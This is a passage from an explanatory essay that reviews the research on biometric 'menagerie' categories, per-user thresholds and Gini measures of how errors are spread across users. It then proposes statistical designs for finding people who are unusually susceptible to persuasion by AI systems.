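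Even one person's average can hide how much their scores vary. A speaker whose genuine scores average 70 will rarely have trouble passing a threshold of 50 if the scores stay between 65 and 75, but will often have trouble if they range from 40 to 100. Alexander and colleagues therefore also draw each speaker as tall or short and fat or thin, depending on how much their genuine and impostor scores vary. They regard high variability as a sign of an underlying problem, whichever animal the speaker is classed as.

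Sgroi et al. (2013) note that the animal schemes identify people who can cause errors but do not explain why impostors match a particular person. They add that the older and newer schemes often give conflicting evidence.

### Whether people keep their category

If the animal labels describe people, a person should keep the same label when the algorithm or the data changes. Early studies couldn't check this. Wittman et al. (2006), in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, found these animal types in face recognition, but used only one set of images and one algorithm, and called for tests with others.

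Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011), in *Biometric zoos*, asked whether a goat (a person the system often fails to recognize) for one algorithm and dataset is also a goat for a different algorithm and dataset, and ran experiments with two face recognition algorithms. Karim, Balagani and colleagues (2018), in *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users*, cite the work as finding that a person's results may vary significantly from one algorithm to another.

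In iris recognition, whether someone counts as a weak user can depend on the algorithm and on which eye is scanned. In *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, Paone and Flynn (2011) ran three recognition algorithms on the same set of iris images and classified everyone separately under each. One-third of the people counted as weak users under only one of the three algorithms. Paone and Flynn then classified left and right eyes separately, and for a quarter of the people the two eyes fell into different categories, one of them a weak one.

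Some of this disagreement must come from the cut-offs, because a tiny change in score can move a person who is just inside a category out of it. But this much disagreement would be unlikely if the labels reflected a stable personal trait, particularly when it occurs between the same person's two eyes. Paone and Flynn conclude that labels are reliable only if the operator always uses the same algorithm and keeps left and right eyes in separate datasets.

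Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, go further and call the concept of a menagerie fuzzy and inconsistent. They ran 12 tests on one set of iris images, varying how the software encoded each iris and how it reached a decision. Who counted as a wolf or a goat depended on these settings. In half of the tests, the system could label a comparison undecidable if its score fell within a middle band. When the band was wide enough to cover every ambiguous score, everyone was a sheep. Wolves, lambs and goats appeared as the band narrowed.

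They also object that the difference between wolf and lamb is arbitrary. If one iris matches another, the second matches the first equally well, so the scores can't show which is the wolf. This is a good objection for irises, but it has less force for the 1998 voice data, where the system compared a short segment of one woman's speech with a longer-term model of another's. Dora's speech could match Cleo's model better than Cleo's speech matched Dora's. The correlation of only 0.26 suggests that the most wolf-like women were mostly not the most lamb-like.

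The conditions of a recording can matter as much as the person. NIST reported in 2018 that the accuracy of iris recognition depends mostly on the small fraction of samples with serious quality problems, such as motion blur or a drooping eyelid. Someone who blinked during a photograph would look like a goat until the next one was taken. Impostor scores for faces also depend on image quality, according to *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013). The paper also lists conflicting definitions of a lamb. Some researchers compare a person's highest impostor score with their genuine score, while others check whether the average impostor score passes a threshold.

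Differences between users are well established, but a label seems to describe a person together with a particular algorithm, recording and threshold. This is much like the pairing view of vulnerability.

### Adjusting the system to each user

A label that holds for only one system can still be useful, because the operator of that system can act on it. The simplest remedy is to give each user their own threshold. In the made-up table, no single threshold avoids every error, because it would have to be both below 45 to accept Bea and above 63 to keep Dora out of Cleo's account. Setting the threshold at 43 for Bea, 70 for Cleo and 50 for the other two removes all the errors.

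Lowering a goat's threshold also makes her easier to impersonate. Dora scores 41 when she claims to be Bea, so Bea's lower threshold leaves a margin of only 2 points.

It's also easy to choose perfect thresholds after seeing the scores. Karim and colleagues tested the idea properly, on 736 students and staff at Louisiana Tech University whom a system recognised by the rhythm of their typing. Each person typed at least 3,600 keystrokes in each of two sessions, mostly within a week of each other. The researchers set the thresholds using the first session and measured errors in the second. They compared three methods:

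- A common threshold, the same for everyone, gave an average error of 2.3%. (The error is the mean of a user's miss rate and false alarm rate.)
- A mixed threshold gave 1.5%. The formula is T = b(μ′ + aσ′) + (1 − b)μ, where μ is the user's mean genuine score, and μ′ and σ′ are the mean and standard deviation of impostor scores against that user. The constants a and b are the same for everyone. The threshold therefore falls somewhere between a typical impostor's score and the user's own typical score.
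- An individual threshold, chosen to minimise each user's own errors in the first session, gave 1.1%.

The people with the highest errors gained the most from individual thresholds. The highest error for any user fell from 47% under the common threshold, which is about as bad as guessing, to 18% under individual thresholds.

These were different people. The first had mostly typed random strings of letters instead of writing answers as the other participants did. Under the common threshold, the system rejected 94% of this person's genuine samples because they looked so unlike normal typing. But the typing was consistent, and with an individual threshold this person was no longer among the two worst. The system had failed this user mainly because it applied a threshold based on the whole population to everyone.

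Individual thresholds gave the lowest error for 572 of the 736 users, but at least one other method did better for the remaining 164. One likely reason is noise, since each individual threshold is based on a limited number of samples from one person on one day.

Score normalisation has a similar effect, but it changes the scores instead of the threshold. A simple version subtracts the claimed identity's average impostor score from each score, then divides the result by the gap between that identity's average genuine and impostor scores. Genuine attempts then average 1 for every user, and impostor attempts average 0. Dora's attempt to pass as Cleo falls from 63 to (63 − 54) / (84 − 54) = 0.3, while Bea's attempt under her own name becomes 1. A common threshold of 0.9 would now work for all four women.

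A user's average genuine score is hard to estimate reliably because a system usually has few genuine samples from each user. In *Revisiting Doddington's Zoo*, Poh, Bengio and Ross (2006) developed a form of normalisation with added constraints that keep it stable when genuine samples are scarce. They also developed a way to choose, for each user, whether to combine several biometric systems or use only the best one. In 15 experiments, this did significantly better than the leading methods that combine scores in the same way for everyone.

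All these remedies need repeated measurements of the same person, which an experiment with one conversation per participant doesn't provide.

### Measuring how concentrated the errors are

Animal labels sort users into separate groups, although the differences between users are continuous. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (Eberz, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring how unevenly errors are spread across users, without labelling anyone. It proposed this for systems that keep checking a user's identity during a session, for example from their walk, typing or eye movements.

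In such systems, the same average can result from two different patterns of error. A system that accepts 10% of impostor samples might accept every impostor 10% of the time and soon catch them all, or it might accept one impostor in ten all of the time and never catch that person. Eberz and colleagues call the first kind of error random and the second systematic. The difference resembles the one between the imaginary systems A and B, where an average of 2 points came either from everyone or from 4% of people.

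Readers can rarely tell the two apart from published evaluations. *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (Eberz, 2018) reviewed 25 systems and found that most papers reported an equal error rate or similar averages. Only two gave results for each pair of users.

The proposed remedy is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income. To calculate it, line the users up from the lowest error to the highest and work out what share of all the error each portion of the line accounts for. The error rates that Karim and colleagues give for each fifth of their typists, under individual thresholds, make a convenient example:

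| Fifth of users | Average error | Cumulative share of all error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 0.33% | 6.6% |
| Third | 0.63% | 18.9% |
| Fourth | 1.22% | 42.8% |
| Highest | 2.91% | 100% |

Plotting the last column gives the Lorenz curve. If everyone had the same error, the curve would be a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The more of the total error a few people account for, the further the curve sags below the diagonal and the smaller the area beneath it. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area.

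Here the area consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide. The height of each strip is the average of the curve's values at its two edges:

0.2 × (0 + 0.033 + 0.128 + 0.309 + 0.714) ≈ 0.237

The Gini coefficient is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.237, or about 0.53. The true value is somewhat higher, because this calculation treats everyone within each fifth as identical. The coefficient would be 0 for system A and 0.96 for system B.

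Eberz and colleagues applied the measure to 16 datasets covering gait, mouse movements, eye movements and touchscreen gestures. For false rejects, the coefficient was 0.55 for touchscreen gestures and 0.93 for eye movements recorded in a single session. A high value isn't always bad, because if nearly all false rejects fall on a few people, the operator can find out what is wrong or let those people log in another way. For false accepts, a high value suggests that certain impostors get through every time.

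The most striking claim in the paper is that improving a system's average can make it less secure. Pupil size is one of the most distinctive features in eye-movement recognition, but it changes little over time, so the system keeps confusing two people whose pupils are similar. Including it lowered the average error and raised the concentration of false accepts. The thesis by Eberz gives the figures for 30 users:

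| Training and test data | Pupil size | Equal error rate | Gini coefficient (false accepts) | Impostor–victim pairs always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Included | 6.9% | 0.92 | 2% |
| Same session | Left out | 19.8% | 0.77 | 9% |
| Different sessions | Included | 8.0% | 0.90 | 2% |
| Different sessions | Left out | 17.1% | 0.74 | 3% |
| Two weeks apart | Included | 8.4% | 0.87 | 1% |
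| Two weeks apart | Left out | 17.5% | 0.74 | 5% |

By the measure in the last column, however, pupil size made the system safer in all three comparisons. Thirty users make 870 pairs of impostor and victim. Within a single session, the system always accepted the impostor in about 17 of these pairs when it used pupil size, and in about 78 when it didn't. The Gini coefficient rose because total error fell and the persistent errors made up a larger share of what was left. Eberz warns that the count of these pairs is sensitive, since with few samples per user a rate of exactly 100% is hard to distinguish from one slightly below it. Even so, these figures don't show that improving the average made the system less secure.

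The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on the average error, which Eberz presents as an advantage because it allows comparisons between systems with different error rates. The pupil figures show the drawback, which is that a system can cut everyone's errors and still get a worse coefficient if it cuts them proportionally less for the worst-affected people. The coefficient needs to be read alongside the number of people who are badly affected.

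Very different distributions can also have the same Gini coefficient. Suppose two systems each have an average error rate of 1%. In one, half the users have an error rate of 2% and the other half have no errors. In the other, 1% of users have an error rate of 51%, and everyone else is at about 0.5%. Both have a Gini coefficient of 0.50, but only the second fails some users more than half the time.

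The Gini coefficient that Eberz and colleagues propose measures how unevenly a system's errors fall on people. Another measure with the same name describes how well a system separates genuine users from impostors. It is a rescaled version of a standard accuracy measure, the probability that a random genuine attempt scores higher than a random impostor attempt, doubled and then reduced by 1. Some security researchers also object to the Gini coefficient on the ground that it only rescales this probability. That part of their objection applies to the second measure, not to the one Eberz and colleagues propose.

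The same critics also argue, correctly, that any single number discards information a designer needs. They prefer charts that show how often each score occurred among genuine users and among impostors, and therefore how far the two groups overlap. But these charts still combine everyone's scores, so they couldn't show whether 50 low scores came from 50 people or from one.

Chance can also produce a high Gini coefficient when errors are rare. If there are ten errors among 100 users, at least 90 users have none, so the coefficient is at least 0.9 even if every user was equally likely to have an error.

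## Applying the biometric tests to persuasion

No published study seems to have used the biometric tests to look for people whom AI systems persuade unusually easily. The adaptation below is therefore a proposal, and some parts are sounder than others.

In the 1998 tests, S(i, j, k) was the score of speech segment i from speaker j against the stored model of speaker k. For persuasion, S(i, u, m) is the change in user u's belief after conversation i with system m, measured in points towards the position the system argued for. A negative score means the user moved away from that position. Each score now involves a person and an AI system, so a table of scores has users as rows, systems as columns and no diagonal.

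### Lambs, wolves and goats among users and systems

In persuasion, a lamb is a user whom many systems move on many issues, and a wolf is a system that moves many users. The test for lambs compares rows, with the null hypothesis that the distribution of S(i, u, m) doesn't depend on the user, u. The test for wolves compares columns, with the null hypothesis that the distribution doesn't depend on the system, m.

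Researchers already look for wolves when they compare how persuasive different models are, though they don't use that term. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points on average, and the August 2024 version moved them 8.6. Costello and colleagues found a much wider gap between models told to argue for a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14, mostly because it argued against the theory instead.

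Researchers can identify a wolf, an unusually persuasive system, from any ordinary experiment by averaging its results over users. To identify a lamb, a user who is unusually easy to persuade, they need to average one user's results over systems and issues, which requires that user to have many conversations.

In biometrics, a goat is someone the system ought to accept but doesn't. Goats are harder to translate to persuasion, because a table without a diagonal has no genuine attempts. The nearest equivalent is someone who ought to change their mind but doesn't, such as a user who isn't persuaded by accurate information or a safety warning.

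The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest how to find such people. After a model tried to talk participants into a conspiracy theory, they had a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this correction lowered average belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before either conversation. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99%, and fell to 10% after the correction, whereas a goat would have stayed near 99%. If many users are goats, warnings and corrections protect fewer people than their average effect suggests.

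### Responses to true and false arguments

Yager and Dunstone's four categories combine a person's genuine and impostor scores. The natural substitutes are a user's average movement towards true conclusions and towards false ones:

| | Moves little towards false conclusions | Moves a lot towards false conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a lot towards true conclusions | Dove: learns from good advice and resists bad advice | Chameleon: follows almost any argument |
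| Moves little towards true conclusions | Phantom: hardly moves at all | Worm: easy to mislead and hard to correct |

Suppose a dove moves 20 points towards true conclusions and 0 towards false ones, a worm does the reverse, and a chameleon moves 10 points towards either. All three move 10 points on average, so a lamb test that ignored whether the arguments were true would give them the same score. It would measure susceptibility but not vulnerability. A chameleon does well with an honest system and badly with a dishonest one, whereas a worm does badly with both.

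The same person could look like a dove on familiar questions and a chameleon on unfamiliar ones, even within a single session. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. When participants had been 90% confident of a different answer, the models were about 17 percentage points more successful with true answers than with false ones. At 50% confidence, the advantage was only about 1 point.

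A person's vulnerability could also depend on the type of influence. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) notes that each biometric produces its own set of animals, so a goat for face recognition is not necessarily a goat for fingerprints. Similarly, someone unmoved by statistics might be persuaded by flattery.

### A study with several conversations per person

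To find any of these users, researchers would need to have each person discuss several issues with several systems, in random order. They would also need to choose at random which system discussed which issue and which side it took.

Some of the conversations would be controls, modeled on those in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs. Control participants in that study had a similarly formatted conversation on an unrelated topic: the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. In the study proposed here, everyone would have both persuasive and control conversations, which would allow a rough estimate of the average effect on each person.

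The controls also show how much people's answers drift without any persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with a language model, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that correlation still leaves changes with a standard deviation of about 9 points (25 × √(2 × 0.06) ≈ 8.7). A 9-point change in one person after a persuasive conversation would therefore be within the normal range of drift.

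A simple model of the scores splits each belief change into parts:

S = μ + U + M + Q + UM + UQ + MQ + E

- μ is the average change over all users, systems and issues.
- U is how much further than average this user moves in general. Lambs have a large U.
- M is how much further than average this system moves people. Wolves have a large M.
- Q is how movable people are on this issue.
- UM, UQ and MQ are the effects of particular pairings. UM is large when one system works unusually well on one user.
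- E is everything else, including drift in answers and the course that a conversation happens to take.

Each part varies from case to case, and its variance is called a variance component. Comparing the variance of U with that of UM would show how much susceptibility is a personal trait and how much it depends on the pairing of user and system.

### How many conversations are enough

The variance components below are made up, but their total is roughly realistic. The margin of error in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues implies that belief changes in the group hearing arguments for a conspiracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points, or a variance of about 300. The split between components is unknown because each participant in this group had only one persuasive conversation.

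| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| User (U) | 50 |
| System (M) | 10 |
| Issue (Q) | 30 |
| User × system (UM) | 20 |
| User × issue (UQ) | 60 |
| System × issue (MQ) | 10 |
| Everything else (E) | 120 |

Suppose researchers score each user by averaging that user's belief changes. The reliability of the score is the share of its variation between people that comes from U. If each of n conversations involves a new issue and a new system, the formula is:

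Reliability = V(U) / (V(U) + [V(UM) + V(UQ) + V(E)] / n)

V stands for variance. If everyone discusses the same issues with the same systems, M, Q and MQ drop out because they raise or lower every score equally. One conversation gives a reliability of 50 / (50 + 200) = 0.20, so four-fifths of the variance in people's scores would come from something other than general susceptibility. Reliability rises to 0.50 with four conversations and 0.80 with sixteen.

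Using fewer systems lowers the reliability, because the luck of the pairing no longer averages out. For one or four systems, V(UM) is divided by the number of systems instead of by n:

| Conversations per person | One system | Four systems | A new system each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

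A common rule of thumb is that a reliability of 0.7 is adequate for research on groups, while decisions about individuals need about 0.9. On these assumptions, twelve conversations with four systems would be enough for research on groups. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 conversations, each with a different system. With only one system, reliability could never exceed 0.71, however many conversations each person had.

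A company that only wants to know who is susceptible to its own chatbot has an easier task, because UM is part of what it wants to measure. Twelve conversations then give (50 + 20) / (70 + 180 / 12), or 0.82. A biometric operator is in a similar position, since it can use a label that holds for only one algorithm.

Even a reliability of 0.71 leaves a lot of doubt about any one person's U. Suppose someone's average after twelve conversations with four systems is 10 points above the group average. The best estimate of that person's U is about 7 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 15.

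Worms are even harder to identify, because identifying them depends on the difference between two scores, each with its own noise. If two scores each have reliability R and correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their difference is (R − r) / (1 − r). With R = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the difference has a reliability of only 0.4, even after each person has had about ten conversations of each kind.

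Such a study is affordable, though not cheap. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so twelve would take each participant 1.8 hours. At the $16.50 an hour that Jones and colleagues paid their online participants, that comes to about $30 per person, or $30,000 for 1,000 people.

### When each person sees only some issues

Few people would sit through a conversation on every issue of interest. Jones and colleagues, for instance, had each participant discuss only 5 of the 30 questions. This makes it unfair to compare people's averages, because some people happen to get issues on which almost anyone would change their view.

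Doddington and colleagues used the Durbin test partly because it copes with gaps in the table. Their only gaps were on the diagonal, where a speaker met her own model, but the test also works when people skip issues. In this made-up example, four people each discuss three of four issues with the same system:

| | Rail | Zoning | Diet | Abortion | Average change | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
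| Ana | 21 | 9 | 9 | – | 13 | 3 |
| Ben | 22 | 10 | – | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Caro | 23 | – | 10 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Dev | – | 11 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Ana has the highest average change and Dev the lowest. But Ana skipped abortion, on which nobody moved much, and Dev skipped rail, on which everybody moved a lot. Ranking people within each issue corrects for this. Dev moved furthest on every issue he discussed, so his ranks add up to 9, the highest possible total. The expected total is 6 if all four people are equally susceptible. If the ranks were random, an ordering this consistent would come up only about 2% of the time.

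With several systems, each combination of system and issue would need its own column. The standard test also requires every pair of people to share the same number of issues (two in this example), which is hard to arrange for thousands of participants. Ranks also ignore the size of differences, so Dev's 1-point lead on zoning counts as much as a 50-point lead would. The model with variance components allows unequal numbers of shared issues and takes the size of differences into account, but it makes stronger assumptions about how the parts add up.

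### Where the analogy is weakest

A biometric trial has a right answer, because the speaker either is Ada or isn't, but a conversation about high-speed rail doesn't, so nobody can say whether moving 10 points was a mistake. Researchers can still identify lambs and wolves, because that requires only the size of the movement. They can identify goats, doves and worms only by using questions with answers they can check, such as the physics questions that Jones and colleagues used.

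Researchers still have to decide whether "true" describes an argument's conclusion or the claims that support it. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, only 6% of its claims were clearly false, yet it raised belief in the theory by 4.6 points. The conspiracy theories were overwhelmingly false, so it seems better to classify arguments by their conclusion.

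A more serious problem is that a conversation changes the person. An engineer can repeatedly compare a voice recording with a stored model without changing the voice, but after a persuasive conversation, the user starts the next one from a different position. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, so waiting a few weeks before repeating the same issue wouldn't restore the user's starting position.

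Switching to a new issue helps, but the conversations may still affect one another. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the model hadn't mentioned. In *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), a message in favour of a Pacific trade agreement won about 14 percentage points less support from pro-choice respondents when it also included a pro-life position on abortion. Both positions were in the same message, but a chatbot that has just argued with someone about abortion might also be less able to persuade them about trade.

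A model's success depends heavily on whether people learn that its earlier advice was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants found out after each conversation whether their new answer was correct. A model that had argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations succeeded in the fifth 61% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that had always been right. In the second experiment, participants got no such feedback, and the figures were 89% for the model that had been wrong and 90% for the one that had been right. Success also didn't change systematically from one conversation to the next.

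This suggests that the crossed design can work if researchers save their corrections for the end. Waiting is easy to justify in a single session, but in a study lasting weeks it would leave people with false beliefs until the study ended. Longer studies should probably stick to issues where a temporary mistake does little harm.

Weariness from repeated messages may be less of a concern. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* describes an experiment in which people saw advertisements about distracted driving for nearly two weeks. The advertisements provoked more resistance than control messages did, but there was little sign of a trend over time, except that anger grew with further exposures.

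A chatbot also reacts to the person, unlike a matching algorithm with fixed rules. When Jones and colleagues told a model to defend a false answer, it gave up in 11% of conversations where the participant initially disagreed and in under 3% where the participant agreed. A stubborn user therefore faces less persuasion, which partly explains why they look more resistant. The model also conceded more often in later conversations, from 0.8% of first conversations to 9% of fifth ones, possibly because it kept all the earlier conversations in its memory.

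Starting each conversation with an empty memory would remove one possible cause of that rise. Researchers who want to measure the person alone could show everyone the same written messages, but these persuade less. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a bare hint naming the answer succeeded 17% of the time, and a conversation 42%. For assessing risk, the score from real conversations is probably better, since it includes the effect of how the system responds to the user.

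People's beliefs are easier to change on some issues than on others, and fingerprint tests have no equivalent of this variation. Costello and colleagues measured the gap in belief change between arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it. The gap was 39 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51. The term Q and the ranking within issues deal with these differences.

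They don't account for an issue being easy for one person and hard for another. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one the participant had little confidence about (around 22% on average), and the models succeeded 84% of the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and success in conversations fell to 42%. If differences like this account for most of the variation, UQ will be large and few people will be lambs in general. Choosing issues on which each participant is about equally confident would make the comparison fairer.

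The small number of trials per person is a practical obstacle, not a flaw in the analogy. But longer studies lose participants, and those who stay may not be typical.

### Whether susceptibility is stable

*An Overview of Persuasibility Research* (Janis and Hovland, 1959) defined a "persuasibility factor" as an attribute on which people differ consistently in their response to one or more kinds of persuasive communication. Such a factor could be a general susceptibility to every kind of message or a susceptibility to only one.

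In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) repeatedly exposed the same people to influence strategies so they could estimate how each strategy affected each person. In their first experiment, the effects varied widely, and the estimates were negative for many participants.

This is some of the best evidence that people differ, but noise alone would produce some negative estimates. If the components have the made-up values above, the average change is 10 points, and everything that varies follows a bell curve, about 8% of people would tend to move away from whatever a system argued. Roughly twice as many, about 16%, would have a negative average after four conversations with four systems.

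*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) may contain the longest series of chatbot conversations with the same people. Its public dataset, collected in Italy, covers 770 adults who each had four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four weeks.

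Anyone could use these data to check whether the same people report large changes every week, but a positive result would be hard to interpret. Each participant kept the same topic and model throughout, so U, UM and UQ stay constant from week to week. In the made-up example, the correlation between weeks would be (50 + 20 + 60) / 250, or 0.52, although general susceptibility (U) contributes only 50 / 250, or 0.20. Some people may also report large changes because they favour the high end of a rating scale.

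Jones and colleagues varied the questions, which is closer to the crossed design. Participants in three of their experiments also completed a questionnaire about general susceptibility to persuasion. Advisers succeeded about 4 percentage points more often with people who scored one standard deviation higher. This suggests that susceptibility is partly a stable trait, but the questionnaire captures only a little of that trait at best.

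Measuring how much people differ overall requires far fewer conversations per person than identifying individual lambs. Two are enough if many people have them on different issues and with different systems. Once the average for each issue and system is subtracted, the correlation between people's first and second belief changes estimates U's share of the variance, which is 0.20 in the made-up example. With 10,000 people, that estimate would be accurate to within about 0.02. Control conversations would show how much of the correlation comes from people whose answers shift regardless of what they have just discussed.

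The first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 29,560 participants, included two rounds of conversations. Its data are public, but nobody seems to have published this correlation from them.

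## Telling real differences between people from noise

Most persuasion experiments give each participant only one conversation, so researchers can't average a person's results over several. They can still learn something about how much people differ, because an AI system that affects people unequally usually changes the spread of their answers as well as the mean.

### Two possible outcomes for each person

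Statisticians define an individual effect using two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have after talking to the AI, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have in the control condition. The individual effect is the difference, τ = Y(1) − Y(0). In this made-up example, the outcome is the change in a person's belief from the start of the study to the end:

| | Change with the AI, Y(1) | Change without it, Y(0) | Individual effect, τ | Group | What researchers see |
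|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 18 | 2 | AI | 20 |
| Lena | 4 | 4 | 0 | AI | 4 |
| Jon | −3 | −5 | 2 | Control | −5 |
| Kofi | 45 | −5 | 50 | Control | −5 |

Kofi is by far the most susceptible of the four, but he was in the control group and his result looks exactly like Jon's. Ines appears to have changed a lot, although the AI hardly affected her.

Random assignment solves this problem for averages. It also shows how outcomes are distributed with the AI and without it, but not which Y(1) and Y(0) belong to the same person. In *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, Fan and Park (2010) show how to use such data to estimate bounds on the distribution of individual effects.

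### Why the people who moved most may not be the most susceptible

A person's change during a test can include more than the AI's effect on them, so the people who change most may not be the most susceptible. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who improve. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, point out that a patient's improvement in a drug trial combines the drug's effect with the placebo effect, spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean.

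Suppose that without any AI, people's answers drift up or down with a standard deviation of 15 points, following a bell curve. System A adds 2 points to everyone's change, and system B adds 50 points to 4% of people's. Out of 1,000 people in each condition, the number who rise by at least 30 points would be about:

- 23 in the control group
- 31 with system A
- 58 with system B

System B had no effect on about 22 of the 58 people. The 31 people with system A are no more susceptible than the other 969, because the effect was 2 points for everyone.

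Regression to the mean adds a more systematic error. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10.6 points in each answer would produce a drift of 15 points (10.6 × √2 ≈ 15). Suppose true beliefs average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who answers 20 probably holds a somewhat higher belief and happened to answer low. Their expected second answer is about 27, so they appear to move up 7 points without any persuasion. People who start near the top appear to move down for the same reason. A researcher who compared sceptics with believers could easily mistake these shifts for a difference in susceptibility.

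The limits of the scale also distort the comparison. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however persuasive they find the conversation.

### Comparing the spread of the two groups

The control group drifts as well, which makes it possible to separate drift from effects for the group as a whole. Since Y(1) = Y(0) + τ, the variances are related by:

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(τ) + 2Cov(Y(0), τ)

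We can estimate Var(Y(1)) from the AI group and Var(Y(0)) from the control group. Var(τ) measures how much the AI's effect varies between people. The covariance between Y(0) and τ is positive if the AI has larger effects on people whose outcomes would have been high without it, and negative if it has larger effects on people whose outcomes would have been low.

For system A, every τ is 2, so Var(τ) and the covariance are both zero and the variance stays at 15² = 225. For system B, Var(τ) is 0.04 × 0.96 × 50² = 96. If the covariance is zero, the variance rises to 321 and the standard deviation rises from 15 to 17.9.

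An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would probably detect this. The difference in variance of 96 would be more than four times its standard error, while the average effect of 2 points would be only 2.7 times its standard error. With 100 people per group, the difference in variance would be about 1.4 times its standard error, which could easily be chance.

Milder heterogeneity is much harder to detect. If a system moved 20% of people by 10 points, the average effect would again be 2, but the variance would rise only from 225 to 241. Researchers would need roughly 6,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. In simulations, Mills, Higgins and colleagues likewise found that single trials rarely detect heterogeneity unless they are very large (*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, 2021). They recommend pooling differences in variance across trials.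 This requires only each group's size and standard deviation, which many persuasion studies could supply.

A larger variance in the AI group can have causes other than the AI affecting some people more than others. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists several possible ones, including selective dropout and the properties of the measurement, and recommends treating a comparison of variances as a screening test. In a persuasion study, for example, people whom the AI annoyed might quit before the final question. Most standard tests of equal variance, though not Levene's test, assume that outcomes follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when many people answer exactly 0, 50 or 100.

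### How real differences can cancel out

Equal variances don't prove equal effects either. In system B, a covariance of −48 between Y(0) and τ, or a correlation of −0.33, would exactly cancel the increase in variance. This happens if the 40 people whom system B moves would otherwise have averaged 25 points below everyone else. The system moves them 50 points, to an average of 25 points above everyone else, which leaves the overall variance unchanged.

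How likely this is depends on the outcome researchers choose. If the outcome is final belief, it's quite plausible, because a system might work mainly on sceptics who start at 30 while other people start at 55. If the outcome is change in belief, the same 40 people's beliefs would have had to fall sharply without the AI, which is less likely. Researchers should therefore compare the variances of both changes and final beliefs. Changes also usually vary less from person to person, so differences of a given size in the AI's effect are easier to see.

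A negative covariance can even shrink the spread. Mills and colleagues reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression in which 210 people completed the four-month follow-up. Depression scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 in the control group, a difference in variance of −57 (confidence interval −118 to 4). The therapy seemed to help the most depressed people most, which pulled the scores closer together. Adjusting for how depressed people were at the start shrank the difference to −21.

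Treatments may commonly reduce the spread of outcomes. A review of 208 trial papers, *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, found that the variance of outcomes was about 11% lower in treated groups on average. Persuasion could easily have the same effect. Suppose an AI moves everyone's belief a fifth of the way to 100. Someone who would have ended at 10 moves 18 points and someone who would have ended at 90 moves 2, but the standard deviation of final beliefs falls by 20%. A researcher who looked only for a larger spread would miss the difference in how far people moved.

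Since the covariance is unknown, the standard deviation of individual effects could be anywhere between the difference of the two groups' standard deviations and their sum. For system A, that range is 0 to 30 points. The data would fit either a constant effect of 2 points or very large effects in both directions.

Deciding whether to take such possibilities seriously requires judgement. Volkmann and colleagues analysed 169 antidepressant trials with 58,687 patients. The average benefit was only about 2 points on a common depression scale, and the standard deviation with the drugs was almost the same as with placebo (a ratio of about 1.01). Many psychiatrists believe that the average hides a group of patients who benefit a lot. Individual effects could have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, but only if their correlation with patients' improvement on placebo were about −0.42. Volkmann and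 colleagues think the drugs' effects are unlikely to vary substantially between patients, though they can't rule it out.

Someone who thinks persuasion affects most people similarly could look for this kind of evidence. If the outcome were final belief, the evidence would be weaker for persuasion than for antidepressants, because people who already agree with the AI have little room to move, which alone creates a negative covariance.

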